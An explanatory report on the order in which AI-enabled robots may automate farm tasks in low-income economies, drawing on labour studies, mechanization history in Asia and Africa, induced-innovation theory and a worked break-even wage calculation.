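# Which Farm Tasks Will AI-Enabled Robots Automate First in Low-Income Economies?

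## What exactly is being forecast, and what does farm work in poor countries consist of?

Farm automation means using a machine to do some or all of the sensing, deciding and guiding that a person would otherwise do in farm work. In rich countries, animals and engines had replaced most human muscle before computers began to replace human attention. Most farmers in the poorest countries still work by hand, and many families turn the soil with a hoe. A forecast of automation there has to cover which jobs robots will take over, in what order and roughly when.

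A maize farmer in the United States produces 1,470 kg per hour of work and one in Kenya produces 1.2 kg, according to figures from the economist Douglas Gollin cited in Daum (2022), *Agricultural mechanization and sustainable agrifood system transformation in the Global South*. American yields are less than ten times higher, so most of the gap comes from the greater number of hours Kenyan farmers work per hectare. About 80% of farmers in sub-Saharan Africa rely on manual labour, according to an estimate in the same paper. Farming occupies 65% of the region's labour force, according to a 2008 International Labour Organization figure cited in Paresys, Saito and colleagues (2018), *Feeding the world while reducing farmer poverty?* In high-income countries the share is a few per cent.

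### Terms

Mechanization replaces human muscle with animal or engine power while a person still guides the work. Ploughing behind a two-wheeled tractor is mechanized, and by Daum's definition, so is ploughing behind an ox. Automation also replaces some of the guiding. For example, a soil-moisture sensor that switches an irrigation pump on and off replaces a person's decisions about when to irrigate. A farm robot does physical work and guides itself for at least part of the task, like a drone that steers itself along a route while spraying a field. Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that controls a machine acting in the physical world, such as a trained model that uses a weeder's camera images to tell seedlings from weeds and move the blade accordingly.

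A farm robot may use little AI. A drone flying a mapped route needs accurate positioning but very little judgement, while a weeding robot has to make a decision at every plant. Economists similarly distinguish power-intensive tasks, such as ploughing, from control-intensive tasks, such as weeding. Machines have usually taken over the power-intensive tasks first.

Low-income economies are those in the lowest of the World Bank's four income groups, with a gross national income of $1,175 or less per person in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). Lower-middle-income economies go up to $4,635 and upper-middle-income economies up to $14,375. The low-income group has shrunk from 30% of the world's economies in 1987 to 11% now, the World Bank reports in *Who moves up and why?* (2026). The World Bank's list for the previous year named 25 countries, all in sub-Saharan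 Africa except Afghanistan, North Korea, Syria and Yemen.

Togo has since moved out of the low-income group, mainly because new census results cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its estimated income per head. Its farming did not change when it was reclassified, so the income threshold does not mark a boundary between two kinds of agriculture.

### A hectare of rice and a hectare of maize

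Paresys and colleagues followed 132 rice fields in two villages in Benin between 2012 and 2014, and measured labour in eight-hour person-days. In Zonmon, in the south, farmers irrigate and transplant their rice. At the end of January they start clearing weeds and old straw and building bunds, the low earth banks that hold water on the field. Next they till the soil by hand, puddle it (work it wet until it turns to mud), and set out seedlings about sixteen days old. They plant an average of 26 clumps per square metre, or about 260,000 per hectare. Most farmers weed once by hand within the next forty days, and most spread fertilizer once.

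When the grain ripens, workers chase birds away from dawn until nightfall by shouting and running. They harvest around mid-May, cutting and threshing the grain by hand.

Rice farming in Pelebina, in the north-west, takes much less labour. Farmers there use direct seeding, sowing straight into rain-fed fields at the end of June. They weed with a hoe, do no bird-scaring, and harvest by early December. Their fields yield 2.3 tonnes a hectare, compared with 4.8 in Zonmon, but a day's work produces 17 kg of rice, compared with 8 kg in Zonmon.

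For maize, Malawi is the best match to the low-income group. *Trade-offs and synergies between yield, labor, profit, and risk* (Komarek, Koo and colleagues, 2018) uses a survey of 121 households in Malawi's Golomoti area covering the 2012–13 season. Families clear the old stalks in June and July and work them into the soil from August to October while they build ridges for the maize. In November and December, they finish the ridges while also planting, weeding for the first time and applying the first fertilizer. Weeding continues through January and February, and harvest is in March and April.

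Person-days per hectare, with hired labour in brackets where Paresys and colleagues recorded it:

| Task | Irrigated, transplanted rice, Zonmon | Rain-fed, sown rice, Pelebina | Maize, central Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing, land preparation and planting | 235 (134) | 70 (7) | about 125, including fertilizing and spraying |
| Weeding | 66 (29) | 36 (0) | 61 |
| Fertilizing | 2 (0) | 0 (0) | in the figure above |
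| Bird scaring | 324 (49) | none | not reported |
| Harvest and threshing | 100 (20) | 62 (0) | 31, including other post-harvest work |
| Total | 727 (231) | 168 (7) | 217 |

The Malawian figures fit the Kenyan one. Average maize yields in Golomoti were about 1,550 kg per hectare, which works out at 7 kg per person-day, or a little under 1 kg per hour. *Towards estimating the economic cost of invasive alien species* also supports the weeding figure, with an average of 54.6 person-days per hectare of maize across 24 African studies.

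Rice in Zonmon takes about 5,800 hours of labour a hectare. *Sustainable intensification for a larger global rice bowl* reports between 7 and 900 hours across 32 rice-growing systems around the world, with the United States, Australia and Uruguay under 40. Much of Zonmon's excess is time spent guarding the crop from birds. A guard takes as long over a small field as over a large one, and the average field in Zonmon measured 0.14 hectares, so one adult on watch through a thirty-day ripening period already amounts to 210 person-days a hectare, compared with 23 for rice farmers in the Senegal River valley. In Mwea, Kenya, bird scaring is the most expensive task in rice farming, according to *Investigating the impact of rice blast disease*, because a farmer has to pay someone for about six weeks whether the field covers half an acre or two acres.

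Zonmon is therefore a good guide to the sequence of tasks and a poor one to the usual amount of work. For the individual tasks, the earlier studies that Paresys and colleagues collected give these ranges:

- 20 to 140 person-days a hectare for preparing land by hand
- 30 to 60 for transplanting
- 30 to 80 for weeding
- 20 to 90 for harvesting
- 7 to 10 for threshing

Labour totals differ as widely between countries. In rain-fed lowland rice, *Assessing rice production sustainability performance indicators and their gaps* reports averages from 30 days a hectare in Sierra Leone to 134 at another site in Benin. Some of that spread may come from differences in how people count labour. Dahlin and Rusinamhodzi (2019), in *Yield and labor relations of sustainable intensification options for smallholder farmers*, reviewed 28 papers on maize, most of them African, and found labour reported in so many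 units that they could not compile absolute totals.

Spraying takes so little time that it hardly shows in any of these numbers, but it matters because of the work it replaces. Paresys and colleagues estimate, from four sprayed fields, that a Zonmon farmer who sprays herbicide once instead of weeding once by hand saves 56 person-days a hectare, which leaves only a few. Claims about "automating spraying" can therefore refer to a drone that replaces a man with a knapsack sprayer, which saves very little labour, or to one that brings herbicide to a family who used to weed by hand, which saves a great deal.

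The timing of farm work matters as much as the total amount. A day saved in a slack month is worth less to a family than a day saved in December, when the same people have to plant, weed and fertilize. According to Dahlin and Rusinamhodzi, farmers who are short of labor usually plant late, miss part of the rains, and lose yield to weeds they could not reach in time.

### Who does the work

A smallholder is a farmer who works a small area, usually under two hectares, mostly with family labour. The share of hired labour varies widely. In Pelebina hired workers supplied 7 of the 168 person-days. In Zonmon they supplied nearly a third of the total, and more than half of the clearing, land preparation and transplanting. Rice farmers in Mwea also depend heavily on hired workers. Baudron, Misiko and colleagues gathered detailed labour records at eight sites in four countries for *A farm-level assessment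 of labor and mechanization in Eastern and Southern Africa*. INRA's *African smallholder agriculture is ready for mechanization* (2019), a short account of their work, lists the near-total reliance on family labour among the myths they disproved. Although family labour may cost no cash, it is not plentiful. At all eight sites, a shortage of labour, or of animal or tractor power, limited what the land produced.

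Women supply 40% of household labour on crops across six African countries, according to the national surveys analysed by Palacios-Lopez, Christiaensen and Kilic (2017) in *How much of the labor in African agriculture is provided by women?* Their share ranges from 24% in Niger to 56% in Uganda. These figures are below the commonly cited 60–80% of Africa's farm labour, which the paper traces to an undocumented statement from 1972. Baudron and colleagues found still lower shares, 7–35%, at their sites.

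In most of the six countries, women's share of the labor hardly varies from task to task, which is the more useful finding for a forecast organized by task. Malawian women do 53% of land preparation, 53% of planting and weeding, and 51% of harvesting. Niger and Ethiopia differ somewhat, with women doing a smaller share of land preparation than of harvesting. The division used to be much sharper in semi-arid India. *Understanding nutritional outcomes through gendered analysis of time-use patterns in semi-arid India* reports that women there worked mostly at sowing, weeding and harvesting in 1975–76 and only later took on other operations. A weeding machine would have replaced mainly women in an Indian village of that time, but would replace women and men about equally in Malawi.

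### Four different claims

People who say that robots will take over a farm task may mean any of four things:

1. A robot can do the task in a trial.
2. The robot costs less than the alternative.
3. Most farmers use it.
4. Workers lose income because of it.

None of these guarantees the next. In Zonmon, for example, farmers used herbicide on 22% of fields, even though it would have spared a family about eight days of weeding on an average field. Enough for that field cost 2,800 CFA francs, which Paresys and colleagues judged affordable. The researchers don't establish why use was so low, though they mention risks to health and wildlife. Robots face more obstacles than herbicide does. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization found no small-scale farmers using robots with AI in the 27 case studies of farm automation it assembled for *The State of Food and Agriculture 2022*. It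 listed difficulties including price, a lack of digital skills and data infrastructure, and having no one nearby to repair the machine.

Whether a robot causes displacement, meaning loss of income, depends on who was doing the work. If the same weeding robot reached both villages in Benin, hired workers in Zonmon could lose up to 29 paid days per hectare. In Pelebina, where families do practically all the weeding, almost nobody would lose wages, and the families would have 36 days per hectare for something else.

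The forecast is about the third claim. A task counts as automated when most farmers use a robot for it, whether they own or hire the machine. The sections on existing machines, weeding, transplanting, harvesting and general-purpose robots cover what robots can do and how widely farmers use them. Past mechanization and hire services are also relevant to use. Cost has its own section, and displacement comes after the individual tasks.

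Keeping the claims apart also helps because most of the evidence comes from countries outside the low-income group. The World Bank classes India, Kenya and Bangladesh as lower-middle-income and China as upper-middle-income. Results about capability are the most likely to apply elsewhere. If a machine can tell rice from weeds in Bangladesh, it can probably learn to do so in Mali, provided it is trained on local varieties and can get into the fields. Costs have to be worked out again with local wages and machine prices. Lower wages weaken the case for a machine, but the case is stronger where each hectare takes more days of hand labour. Philippine rice farmers needed only 61 person-days a hectare in 2016–17, according to PhilRice's *Rice Farming Practices in the Philippines*, compared with 168 in Pelebina.

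Evidence about how widely a machine is used applies least well to other countries, because use depends on dealers, mechanics, credit and roads as well as on the machine. The latest regional counts in Daum's paper, mostly from 2009, show 22 tractors per 1,000 farm workers in South Asia and one in sub-Saharan Africa. The counts are old and ignore hire services, but these flaws are unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. The two regions are closer in output per worker. Value added per farm worker in South Asia is about 1.3 times the sub-Saharan level, compared with six to seven times in East Asia and the Pacific. India is therefore a better guide than China to what a day of farm work is worth in a low-income economy, but it is unreliable for predicting how quickly a machine would spread.

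## In what order have farm tasks been mechanized so far, and why?

In most of the world, machines have taken over power-intensive farm tasks first, and people have kept doing control-intensive ones for longer, often for decades.

In *Agricultural Intensification and Technical Change in Sub-Saharan Africa*, the economists Binswanger and Pingali (1986) formulated this pattern as a rule after a study that included visits to 50 villages in ten countries. They sort farm operations by how much power each one needs relative to human judgement. Farmers who get a new source of power use it first for power-intensive operations, even where wages are low. Using it for control-intensive operations pays only where wages are high or rising. They argue that projects promoting a package of equipment for every operation at once therefore usually fail.

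Low wages do little to protect power-intensive jobs from mechanization because people produce so little power. A person can sustain about a tenth of a horsepower through a working day, so a five-horsepower engine can pump roughly as much water as fifty people. Control-intensive tasks such as hoeing also require sight, dexterity and judgement, which no affordable machine had for most of the twentieth century. Daum adds that power-intensive tasks take more labour and are harder on the body, while machines for control-intensive tasks tend to cost more.

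### Where each task falls

A second distinction separates tasks that stay in one place from tasks that move across a field. Daum combines the two in a table that follows one by Pingali (2007), in *Agricultural Mechanization*:

| | Power-intensive | Control-intensive |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | Tillage, harvesting cereals, transport | Planting, weeding, pest control, harvesting specialty crops |
| Stationary | Pumping, threshing, grinding, milling, wood cutting | Cleaning, winnowing, milking |

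Pumping is the clearest example of a task that takes a lot of power but little control. Covering a hectare with one centimetre of water means moving 100 tonnes, yet a person only has to start and refuel the pump. Threshing and milling also take little control, because the machine treats every stalk or grain the same way. Tillage and transport need a driver, but the driver repeats nearly the same pass or trip many times.

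The tasks in the right-hand column require the worker to respond to each plant or animal. Someone weeding has to tell crop from weed every few centimetres and cut the weed without hurting the crop. A fruit picker has to judge ripeness and try not to bruise the fruit, and someone controlling pests has to find out what is attacking the crop and where. Winnowing, which separates grain from chaff, takes little strength but requires constant adjustment to the wind.

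The table's rows differ in how easily farmers can share a machine. Customers can carry grain to a mill one after another, in almost any week of the year. A tractor has to travel to its customers, who may all want it in the same fortnight after the first rain. Diao, Takeshima and Zhang (2020), in *An Evolving Paradigm of Agricultural Mechanization Development*, note that hire markets for threshing machines developed in the United States in the nineteenth century and in Asia in the twentieth, with fewer timing problems than hire markets for tractors.

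Cereal harvesting is hard to classify as either power-intensive or control-intensive. Daum's table lists it as power-intensive, but elsewhere in his paper he groups harvesting with the control-intensive tasks that farmers mechanize once wages rise. Binswanger and Pingali also group harvesting with weeding, as work that people and animals keep doing where land is scarce and other jobs are few. Cutting an even stand of ripe wheat mostly takes force, while cutting rice that has fallen over in a small, wet field takes more care. The rule therefore can't firmly predict when cereal harvesting, one of the larger jobs on the farm, should be mechanized.

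### Why shorter fallows bring in the plough

The order of tasks doesn't explain when a region starts to mechanize. Crowded Asia adopted labour-saving machines before Africa, which long had plenty of land and few workers. The theory of induced innovation, in which people adopt techniques that save whatever is scarce, predicts the opposite order.

Pingali (1987), in *From hand tillage to animal traction*, explains why with a theory of farming systems that goes back to economist Ester Boserup. Where few people live, farmers clear a plot of forest, mostly by burning it, then farm it for a year or two and leave it for 20 to 25 years. They leave the stumps in the ground and plant between them with digging sticks. Soil that has been under trees needs almost no tilling and little weeding.

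A plough would add work to this system. The family would have to dig out the stumps and roots, which is much harder than clearing what grows above the ground. After that, they could no longer rely on regrowing forest to restore the soil, so they would have to fertilize it. They would also have more weeds to control and oxen to look after. Farmers who are short of labour therefore have good reason to refuse a plough.

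As the population grows, or as a new road makes it worthwhile to sell more, families return to the same plot sooner, and forest gives way to bush and then to grass. Once they alternate two or three years of cropping with two or three years of fallow, the ground is hard and full of grass roots, so they must both till and weed. Most of the stumps have gone, and there is grazing for cattle. At this stage a plough finally saves labour. Binswanger and Pingali cite figures showing that work per hectare with hoes alone rises from 770 hours under forest fallow in Liberia to 3,300 hours under annual cropping in Cameroon.

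The field visits fit this account. Farmers tilled by hand in all the forest-fallow cases and in six of nine bush-fallow cases, but in only four of fourteen cases with short grass fallows. Under permanent or nearly permanent cultivation, farmers used animals, tractors or both in 27 of 30 cases. However, the researchers compared different places and did not follow any one place as its fallows shortened.

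Soil and rainfall affect where farmers first adopt the plough. Heavy clay in valley bottoms is almost impossible to work by hand, so farmers usually start ploughing there before they plough the slopes. In very dry areas, farmers have to wait for rain before they can plough, and each day spent ploughing delays sowing in a season of under 90 days. This delay may reduce yields more than ploughing increases them.

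Mechanizing a power-intensive task such as ploughing can also make control-intensive tasks more pressing. Pingali reviewed 22 surveys that compared farms with and without animal traction. Farms with animals averaged 6.6 hectares and those without averaged 3.3, but most of the surveys that measured yields found no significant difference. Farmers seem to have bought ploughs to save labour and plant more land, which left them with more to weed and harvest, still largely by hand.

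Pingali's team looked at 17 African projects that tried to move farmers straight from hoes to tractors, without using oxen first, and two had succeeded. Tractors need land cleared of every stump and root, whereas oxen can work around a few stumps. Both successes were on open land, in the grassy savannas of central Sudan and on floodplains in northern Ghana, and both had government subsidies. When Binswanger and Pingali presented their findings in 1985, an audience member objected that tractors were more feasible than oxen where tsetse flies kill cattle. Pingali later replied that if this were true, tractors would be common in tsetse-infested areas, but they weren't.

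Farmers in some densely populated areas, such as Rwanda, Burundi and the Kikuyu districts of Kenya, still use hoes rather than ploughs. They cultivate intensively, but their slopes are too steep for animals or tractors, and the highlands suit tree crops and dairy better than large fields of grain. In Pingali's account, short fallows are necessary but not sufficient for farmers to adopt the plough. Rwanda and Burundi are low-income economies, so this exception matters more in this report than it would in a forecast for Asia.

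When factories and towns draw workers away, farm wages rise and farmers start to pay for machines that replace careful work too. Farm wages in China grew by 8–10% a year between 1997 and 2016, according to figures Daum cites, and the days of labour per hectare halved as machines spread.

### Asia followed the order, with shrinking gaps

In much of Asia, engines already powered pumps, threshers and mills in the 1950s and 1960s, before most farmers had tractors. These engines were often very small. In South Vietnam in the early 1960s, while the government and an American programme promoted large irrigation schemes, farmers were fitting American engines of 3 to 10 horsepower to boats and locally made pumps. One brand, Kohler, became so common that people called any small engine for a boat or pump a "may ko-le" (Biggs and Justice, 2015, *Rural and Agricultural Mechanization*).

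Bangladesh has unusually detailed counts, which Biggs and Justice reproduce. Shallow tubewells draw groundwater, and low-lift pumps raise it from rivers and ponds:

| Machines in Bangladesh | 1977 | 1989 | 1996 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow tubewells | 3,045 | 223,588 | 325,360 | 1,425,136 |
| Low-lift pumps | 28,361 | 57,200 | 41,816 | 150,613 |
| Two-wheel tractors | 200 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 400,030 |

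In 1989 the country had 56 of these pumps and wells for every two-wheel tractor, and by 2010 it had four. These figures are rough. Many participants at a 2013 workshop put the number of two-wheel tractors at 600,000 to 700,000, well above the official count, but an error of that size would not change which machine came first.

Trade policy also affected when tasks were mechanized. Bangladesh restricted imports of Chinese machinery, which officials considered inferior, until the late 1980s. Cheap Chinese tractors spread rapidly once the restrictions ended, whereas the Japanese models that an aid programme had introduced in the 1970s were never widely adopted. The lack of an affordable machine can therefore delay the mechanization of a power-intensive task for years. The engines probably helped too, since the same kind of single-cylinder diesel could run a pump, a tiller, a thresher or a boat,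 and mechanics who repaired one could repair the others.

This record is more applicable to low-income economies than most Asian evidence, because Bangladesh was a low-income economy throughout the period in the table. But Bangladesh was flatter, wetter and much more crowded than most of rural Africa.

Tillers could spread fast once conditions suited them. In north-east Thailand, a region of rain-fed farming, the number of two-wheel tractors rose from 40,000 in 1983 to 1.25 million in 2003. By then 47% of farm households owned one and 89% used one. Machines now prepare up to 90% of India's farmland and over 85% of the rice land in Bangladesh, China, Myanmar and Sri Lanka, according to estimates in Daum's paper. Harvesting is still less mechanized, although combine harvesters are spreading.

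The lag between mechanizing ploughing and mechanizing harvesting has been much shorter in the countries that mechanized last. Myanmar reformed its land and banking laws in 2011. Diao and colleagues report that in the regions surveyed afterwards, a majority of farmers had adopted machines for preparing land and 40% had adopted them for harvesting. Manufacturers had already developed small harvesters for other Asian markets, so Myanmar's farmers could buy both kinds of machine at nearly the same time. Part of the longer lag in earlier countries was therefore the time engineers took to develop a good harvester.

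### Africa stalled at the tractor

Sub-Saharan Africa had more tractors per farm worker than South Asia in 1960, but South Asia had overtaken it by 1980. According to World Bank figures that Daum reproduces, sub-Saharan Africa had 0.7 tractors per 1,000 farm workers in 1960, 1.1 in 1980 and 1.0 in 2000, while South Asia had 0.2, 2.2 and 10.2. In the latest counts, some of them much older than 2009, sub-Saharan Africa was still at 1.0 and South Asia had reached 21.9.

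Smallholders contributed little to Africa's early lead in tractor use. Large commercial farms, many dating from colonial rule, used tractors, and in the 1960s and 1970s newly independent governments added state farms and public tractor-hire centres. Most of these government schemes failed because they lacked trained operators, fuel and spare parts, some were corrupt, and they brought tractors to many places where farmers had little use for them yet.

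Where the farm workforce is growing, a constant ratio of tractors to workers means that the number of tractors is growing too. The ratio also doesn't account for tractor size. East Asia's figure is 11.1, half the South Asian level, even though East Asian farm workers produce several times as much, so the measure is a poor guide to mechanization as a whole. Still, Pingali wrote in 2007 that adoption in sub-Saharan Africa appeared to be falling, even in Kenya and Zimbabwe, which had been among the first to mechanize.

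More recent surveys show large differences within Africa. About 10% of African crop farmers use tractors and 15% prepare their land with animals. In Ghana, the share of households using tractors ranges from 2% in parts of the forest zone to 88% in parts of the savannah, which fits the argument about stumps. In Niger, a low-income economy, fewer than 1% of farmers use tractors. The five African countries in the book by Diao and colleagues (Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania) are more mechanized than most of the region, so their averages probably overstate mechanization in the poorest countries.

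Grain mills provide evidence for the rule in places where tractors don't. They have been popular in Africa for decades, including where people still till with hoes. Every hoe-farming village that Pingali's team surveyed had bicycles, mechanical mills or both. Pingali took this as evidence that villagers could handle machinery and that repair services would follow demand, so the main obstacle to tractors was that farmers did not need them yet.

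Diao and colleagues accept the theory of demand but think it no longer explains enough. Fallows have shortened in much of Africa and wages have risen in places, but the supply of machines has not kept up with demand as it did in Asia. They blame expensive large tractors, scarce credit, poor roads and taxes on spare parts, among other things. If they are right, knowing which task farmers most want to mechanize doesn't help much in predicting when they will be able to.

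### Transplanters, herbicides and other awkward cases

Japan and Korea mechanized rice transplanting, one of the most delicate jobs in rice farming, long before a farm machine could recognize a seedling. Transplanting by hand means separating fragile seedlings and setting each clump upright in mud. Japanese farmers took up transplanting machines in the 1970s and Korean farmers mostly in the 1980s. They raised the seedlings as even mats in standard trays, so a mechanical claw could tear off a clump at each stroke by repeating the same motion. Wages were rising quickly in both countries, which agrees with the rule, but the use of mats shows that the amount of control a task needs also depends on how farmers grow the crop.

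Herbicides do something similar for weeding. A selective herbicide kills weeds but not the crop, so the person spraying doesn't have to tell them apart. A family with a knapsack sprayer can therefore give up most hand weeding while still tilling with a hoe. This reduces hand labor in weeding, a control-intensive task, before tillage, a power-intensive one, and requires neither an engine nor AI.

In Ethiopia, around 80% of farmers plough with animals, and tractors work only about 1% of plots. But businesses that harvest wheat with combines have appeared in the wheat and barley areas, where large farms are common and the fields are easy to mechanize. Different crops in the same country can therefore be at different stages of mechanization.

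These cases make the rule less reliable for predicting when a particular task will be mechanized. The rule holds up better as a claim about engines, because in each case someone had found a way to do the job with less judgement.

### What happens when judgement gets cheap?

AI lowers the cost of controlling farm machines. Pulling a plough through clay takes the same steel and fuel whether a person or a computer steers. Software that can distinguish a maize seedling from a weed may be expensive to develop, but it costs almost nothing to copy onto another machine.

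One inference from Binswanger and Pingali's definition is that the order could reverse. Control-intensive tasks were not mechanized until wages were high, because machines with enough judgement were expensive or did not exist. If such machines become cheap, a maize-growing family in central Malawi might hire a weeding robot before it hires a tractor. Light machines would also avoid some of the obstacles that kept ploughs out. For example, a drone can spray a field full of stumps. FAO's *Trends and drivers of motorized mechanization around the world* discusses a version of this idea, that digital automation could supersede conventional motorized machinery.

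The opposing argument is that AI will shorten the gaps between mechanizing different tasks without changing their order. Judgement is only one part of a robot's cost. The machine still needs a body, motors, batteries and someone nearby who can repair it, and these cost at least as much in Malawi as elsewhere. Even with AI, weeding stays in the mobile row of the table. A weeding robot has to reach all its customers in the same few weeks, the problem that has made tractors hard to share in dry areas. The heavy work of clearing, preparing and planting also takes about twice as many days as weeding in central Malawi and three and a half times as many in Zonmon, and manufacturers already sell tillers for part of it. On this view, African farmers would follow Myanmar's path, adopting machines for heavy and careful work within a few years of each other but still starting with the heavy work.

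The evidence so far favours shorter gaps between the mechanization of different tasks, rather than a reversal of the order. Spraying drones are spreading in China, where farmers had already mechanized most of their ploughing. The low use of herbicide in Zonmon shows that farmers do not always adopt cheap weed control quickly. But neither case involves the farmers for whom a reversal is most plausible, those who still work with hoes and have access to a machine that can weed or spray by itself. Hoe farmers are the majority in sub-Saharan Africa. If many of them begin paying for a spraying drone or a weeding robot while they still turn the soil by hand, the old order will no longer hold.

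## When does a machine become cheaper than a worker?

A family that weeds by hand has no reason to pay for a weeding robot unless the robot costs less than the labor it saves. The break-even wage is the daily wage at which the two costs are equal; above it, the robot is cheaper. When wages reach this level for many farmers at once, engineers also have more reason to invent machines for them.

### Expensive labour and invention

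In *Induced Innovation and Agricultural Development*, Hayami and Ruttan (1971) apply the theory of induced innovation to farming. When workers become scarce, wages rise relative to the price of land and machinery. Farmers look for ways to manage with fewer workers, and they press equipment firms and public research stations for help. Engineers and scientists who find a solution earn money or prestige. In one of their examples, grain harvesting, the reaper suits one ratio of wages to other prices, and if wages rise relative to those prices and stay higher for long enough, someone develops the combine.

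The economist W. E. G. Salter had objected to this kind of theory because a firm wants to cut its total costs, and a dollar saved on land is worth as much as a dollar saved on labour. High wages therefore give it no obvious reason to favour inventions that save labour in particular. Hayami and Ruttan reply that research money is limited. A firm that can afford to develop only one of two designs will pick the one that saves more at current prices, and where wages are high, that is usually the one that needs fewer workers.

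They tested the theory on the United States and Japan, where relative prices were very different. *International Comparisons of Productivity in Agriculture* (Yamada and Ruttan, 1980) reports that in 1880 an American farm labourer had to work 181 days to earn the price of a hectare of arable land, and a Japanese labourer 1,874 days. Over the next eighty years American farms saved labour, going from 1.8 to 41 horsepower per male worker and from 10 to 46 hectares. Japanese farms reached only about one horsepower and one hectare per male worker, but they saved land, increasing fertilizer use from 13 to 260 kg a hectare and nearly tripling output per hectare.

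Relative prices accounted for more than 80% of the variation in American land and power per worker, but the same regressions worked poorly for Japan. Hayami and Ruttan suggest that the Japanese ratios may have changed too little to show a pattern. Japanese farmers also adopted some equipment for other reasons. Horse-drawn ploughs, for example, tilled deeper and raised yields. With two countries and one observation every five years, it is hard to rule out that general economic growth raised wages and also led farmers to adopt machines, without the higher wages causing the adoption.

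The theory also requires that prices reflect real scarcity and that farmers have some influence over researchers, conditions that poor countries often fail to meet. In South Africa under apartheid, large commercial farmers probably used their political influence to steer research towards saving labour, even though the country had plenty of workers and many smallholders short of land. A family growing a seventh of a hectare of rice in Benin has no comparable influence over a robotics company.

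General scientific progress, such as advances in AI, can make a new machine cheap to develop whatever farm workers earn, and Hayami and Ruttan never argued that farm wages drive all invention. Wages in California or eastern China might induce someone to invent a weeding robot, even though wages in Malawi would not. Malawians could then import it, much as Myanmar's farmers got their small harvesters. The price of an imported machine therefore matters more for low-income economies than local incentives to invent one.

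### What happened when the braceros left

A clearer test came in the United States in December 1964, when the government ended the bracero programme. Since 1942 the programme had brought Mexican labourers to American farms for seasonal work, nearly half a million a year at its height. The government's stated aim in ending it was to raise pay and employment for American farm workers.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied on braceros to different degrees. The most exposed states lost about a third of their hired seasonal workers. The economists' model predicts that wages would have risen by roughly 4% for every tenth of the workforce that left if farmers had kept their old methods and output. The data rule out such an increase. *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017), a summary of the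 research from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that average farm wages rose between 1964 and 1969 by about 14% in states that had employed braceros, whether many or few, and by about 21% in states that had employed none.

Growers had changed their methods instead. Tomato harvesters that roughly doubled output per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but few Californian growers used them until the braceros left. Then they switched very quickly. Adoption did not jump in Ohio, where hardly any braceros had worked. Cotton and sugar beet growers also mechanized faster after the braceros left. No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce or citrus. For most crops of this kind, production in the affected states dropped and stayed down.

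Scarce labour brought in machines without raising wages, and the break-even wage explains how this can happen. Once a machine is on the market, growers start switching to it as soon as wages pass the break-even point, so they need fewer workers and wages stop rising. A forecaster who waits for a surge in farm wages could therefore miss the start of automation. Where farmers can't buy a suitable machine, a shortage of workers instead leads them to grow less of the crop or switch to another.

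Inventors also responded to the loss of bracero workers. San (2020), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, used a text search to match American patents to crops. After 1964, patenting rose sharply for crops that had relied heavily on braceros, relative to crops that had not, and stayed higher for more than fifteen years. The effect was stronger for the tasks that took the most labour. Farmland values fell in the more exposed counties, at least within the states that had used braceros, which suggests that landowners would have preferred keeping the workers to having the new technology.

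Economists could not have predicted from theory alone how plentiful labour would affect what inventors develop, because it discourages machines that replace workers but enlarges the market for anything that makes each worker more productive, such as a better fertilizer. San also points out that if AI puts people out of work and wages fall, the next labour-saving machine becomes less profitable to develop.

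American growers in 1964 had credit, dealers, engineers and a harvester ready to buy. Their experience is good evidence that farmers respond to scarce labour, but a poor guide to how fast they could do so in a country with none of these.

### Calculating the break-even wage

The calculation compares two costs for one hectare. Doing the task by hand takes D days at a daily wage of w, so it costs D × w. A robot has fixed yearly costs, F, made up of the yearly cost of its capital plus maintenance. If it serves H hectares a year, each hectare has to cover F ÷ H. Each hectare also takes E dollars of energy and S days of someone's time to supervise the robot. The two methods cost the same when

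D × w = F ÷ H + E + S × w

Moving the supervision to the left-hand side and dividing gives

**break-even wage = (F ÷ H + E) ÷ (D − S)**

A robot's yearly capital cost is more than its price divided by its working life, because the buyer must borrow the money or give up what it could have earned elsewhere. For a price P, a yearly interest rate r and a working life of n years, the capital cost comes to n equal yearly payments of P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ).

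A hypothetical robot costs $10,000, lasts five years and needs $1,000 of maintenance a year. At 15% interest, the yearly payment is $2,983, so fixed costs total $3,983 a year. On each hectare, the robot uses $2 of energy, replaces 20 days of hand work and needs one day of supervision. If it serves 100 hectares a year, it costs $41.83 a hectare before supervision. Dividing that by the 19 days of labor saved gives a break-even wage of about $2.20 a day, above which the robot is cheaper than workers. If it serves only 20 hectares a year, the break-even wage is about $10.60 a day.

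The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Illustrative robot | Break-even wage at 100 hectares a year | At 20 hectares a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $2.20 | $10.60 |
| Price halved to $5,000 | $1.40 | $6.70 |
| Interest at 5% | $1.85 | $8.80 |
| Three-year life | $2.95 | $14.30 |
| Five days of supervision per hectare | $2.80 | $13.40 |
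| Ten days of hand work replaced | $4.65 | $22.35 |

A half-price robot serving 20 hectares has a break-even wage three times that of the same robot at full price serving 100 hectares. Area matters so much because almost all of this robot's cost is fixed. No smallholder has 100 hectares, so achieving the lower break-even wage depends on hire services that move one machine between many farms.

The season also limits the area a robot can cover. If all the customers need it within the same four weeks, it has to cover 3.6 hectares every day to reach 100 hectares, with no days lost to rain or repairs. In rice fields as small as Zonmon's, that is about 25 fields a day. A robot that works in several seasons, or on several tasks, has a better chance of reaching 100 hectares.

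The break-even wage falls when the robot replaces more days of hand work. Suppose it could do all 61 days of weeding on a hectare of Malawian maize in two passes, covering only 50 hectares a year and using twice as much energy and supervision per hectare. The break-even wage would then be about $1.40, lower than in the original example. But a robot that weeds only between the rows might save half the days or fewer, and the family would still have to walk the whole field to remove the weeds beside each plant.

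The formula also assumes that the harvest and the use of other inputs stay the same. If the robot saves $20 of fertilizer or crop per hectare, subtracting that amount from the numerator lowers the break-even wage in the 100-hectare example to about $1.15. If it crushes $20 worth of seedlings per hectare, the break-even wage rises to about $3.25.

### What farm workers earn

The comparison has to use farm wages in dollars at market exchange rates. Economists often adjust incomes for local prices because a dollar buys more food in Lilongwe than in London, but that adjustment doesn't suit this comparison because imported robots are no cheaper in Lilongwe.

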